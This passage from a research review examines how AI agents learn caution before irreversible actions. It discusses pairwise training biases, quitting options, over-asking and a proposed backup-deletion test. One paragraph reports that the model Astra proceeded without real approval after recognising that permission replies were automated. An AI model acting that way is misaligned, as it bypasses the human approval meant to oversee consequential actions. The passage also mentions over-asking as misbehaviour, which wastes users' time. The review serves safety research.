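Runs that began with an irreversible step had no more critical errors than runs that began with a question. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because an agent that asks first can still make a critical error later, and the steps were not all available at the same points. But the controller had at most about eight examples of runs with both an irreversible first step and a critical error, which makes it hard to learn when such a step is dangerous.

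Training on pairs can also undervalue rare disasters. Suppose going ahead without asking is better than asking by 0.1 in nine cases out of ten, because it saves a question, and worse by 2 in the tenth. On average it is worse by 0.11. But raising the predicted advantage of going ahead towards 0.1 reduces the pairwise penalty in nine cases and increases it by the same amount in only one, so the penalty is lowest at 0.1 and the controller learns to go ahead. Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of mismatch can occur when each step is tried only once. Their controller also learns to predict outcomes directly, which moves its estimates towards the true average, so the result depends on how the two parts of the training are weighted. Trying every step many times and comparing the averages would fix the problem but take more computation.

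SURE-Act is the closest of these methods to learning when to be cautious, but it doesn't learn what is reversible. The researchers label each tool as reversible or irreversible, and the controller takes these labels as given. SURE-Act also defines critical errors by missing authorisation, so an authorised deletion of the only copy of a file doesn't count as one, even if the user would have wanted a backup.

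### Letting the agent quit

An agent that isn't confident can also stop and hand the task back. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this with 12 language models in ToolEmu, a simulator in which a language model imitates the tools. They gave the agents the option to quit but didn't train them to use it. Adding explicit instructions about when to quit worked best, raising average safety by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3 while lowering helpfulness by only 0.03.

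Plain instructions helped a good deal, as they did with OpenAI's confirmation policy, so any training method should have to outperform them. An agent also has to quit before it has left a change half made. An average over many scenarios doesn't show whether the agents quit more readily when the possible damage was permanent.

### The price of asking too often

If a developer rewards an agent only for avoiding damage, the agent's best strategy is to ask before every action. Reviewers would soon stop reading the questions, as Anthropic's testers largely did with permission prompts. Liu and colleagues discourage this by penalizing each question. In one of its tests for GPT-5.6, OpenAI also counts it as misbehaviour when an agent asks for permission although the task is already clear and no policy requires approval. OpenAI used that test to see whether a monitor could detect the behaviour from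 the model's reasoning, not to report how often the models ask.

The results for Astra's office tasks show how often the model caused an unintended outcome, but they too leave out how often it asked for approval and how many tasks it finished. A model that stopped for approval at every step could have caused unintended outcomes 0% of the time. Nothing suggests that Astra did so, and it did better than its predecessor on other measures of finished work. But without both missing numbers, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from asking more often.

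An agent may also ask for permission and then act without it. In the UK institute's simulated exercises, Astra tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, and in some of these its reasoning showed that it had identified the replies as automated. A gate that requires approval avoids this problem.

OpenAI describes an intended behaviour for Astra that is close to graded caution. In Codex, the model can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it is meant to make sensible assumptions about minor matters but wait on consequential decisions. This ties caution to the severity of the consequences as well as their reversibility. OpenAI gives no measurement of how the model's questions vary with what is at stake.

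### How to test for graded caution

None of these studies shows that an agent becomes more careful as an action becomes harder to undo. OpenAI's tests measure whether agents cause damage or cross limits. SURE-Act has only two levels of reversibility and reports no trend between them, and the quitting study measures average safety.

A direct test would keep the command the same and change only the chance of recovery. For example, an agent could be asked to clear out a folder in four versions of the same workspace:

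1. A recent backup exists on another machine, and someone has tested it.
2. A backup exists, but it is three months old.
3. A backup exists inside the folder, so the deletion would remove it too.
4. No backup exists.

Researchers would record how often the agent looks for a backup, makes one, asks the user or simply deletes the folder. An agent that has only learned to avoid `rm` would behave the same way in all four versions. One with graded caution would delete freely in the first and become more careful with each later version. If it treated the third version like the first, it would have the right policy but a poor estimate of reversibility, which needs different training. Asking the agent for its estimate in a separate run would help to distinguish a poor estimate from a poor policy.

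The value of the files would have to vary separately, since an agent should delete temporary files even if they have no backup, but hesitate before deleting a thesis. The researchers would also need tools that were absent from training, and workspaces ordinary enough that the agent doesn't suspect a test. About 200 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of runs where the agent asks a question.
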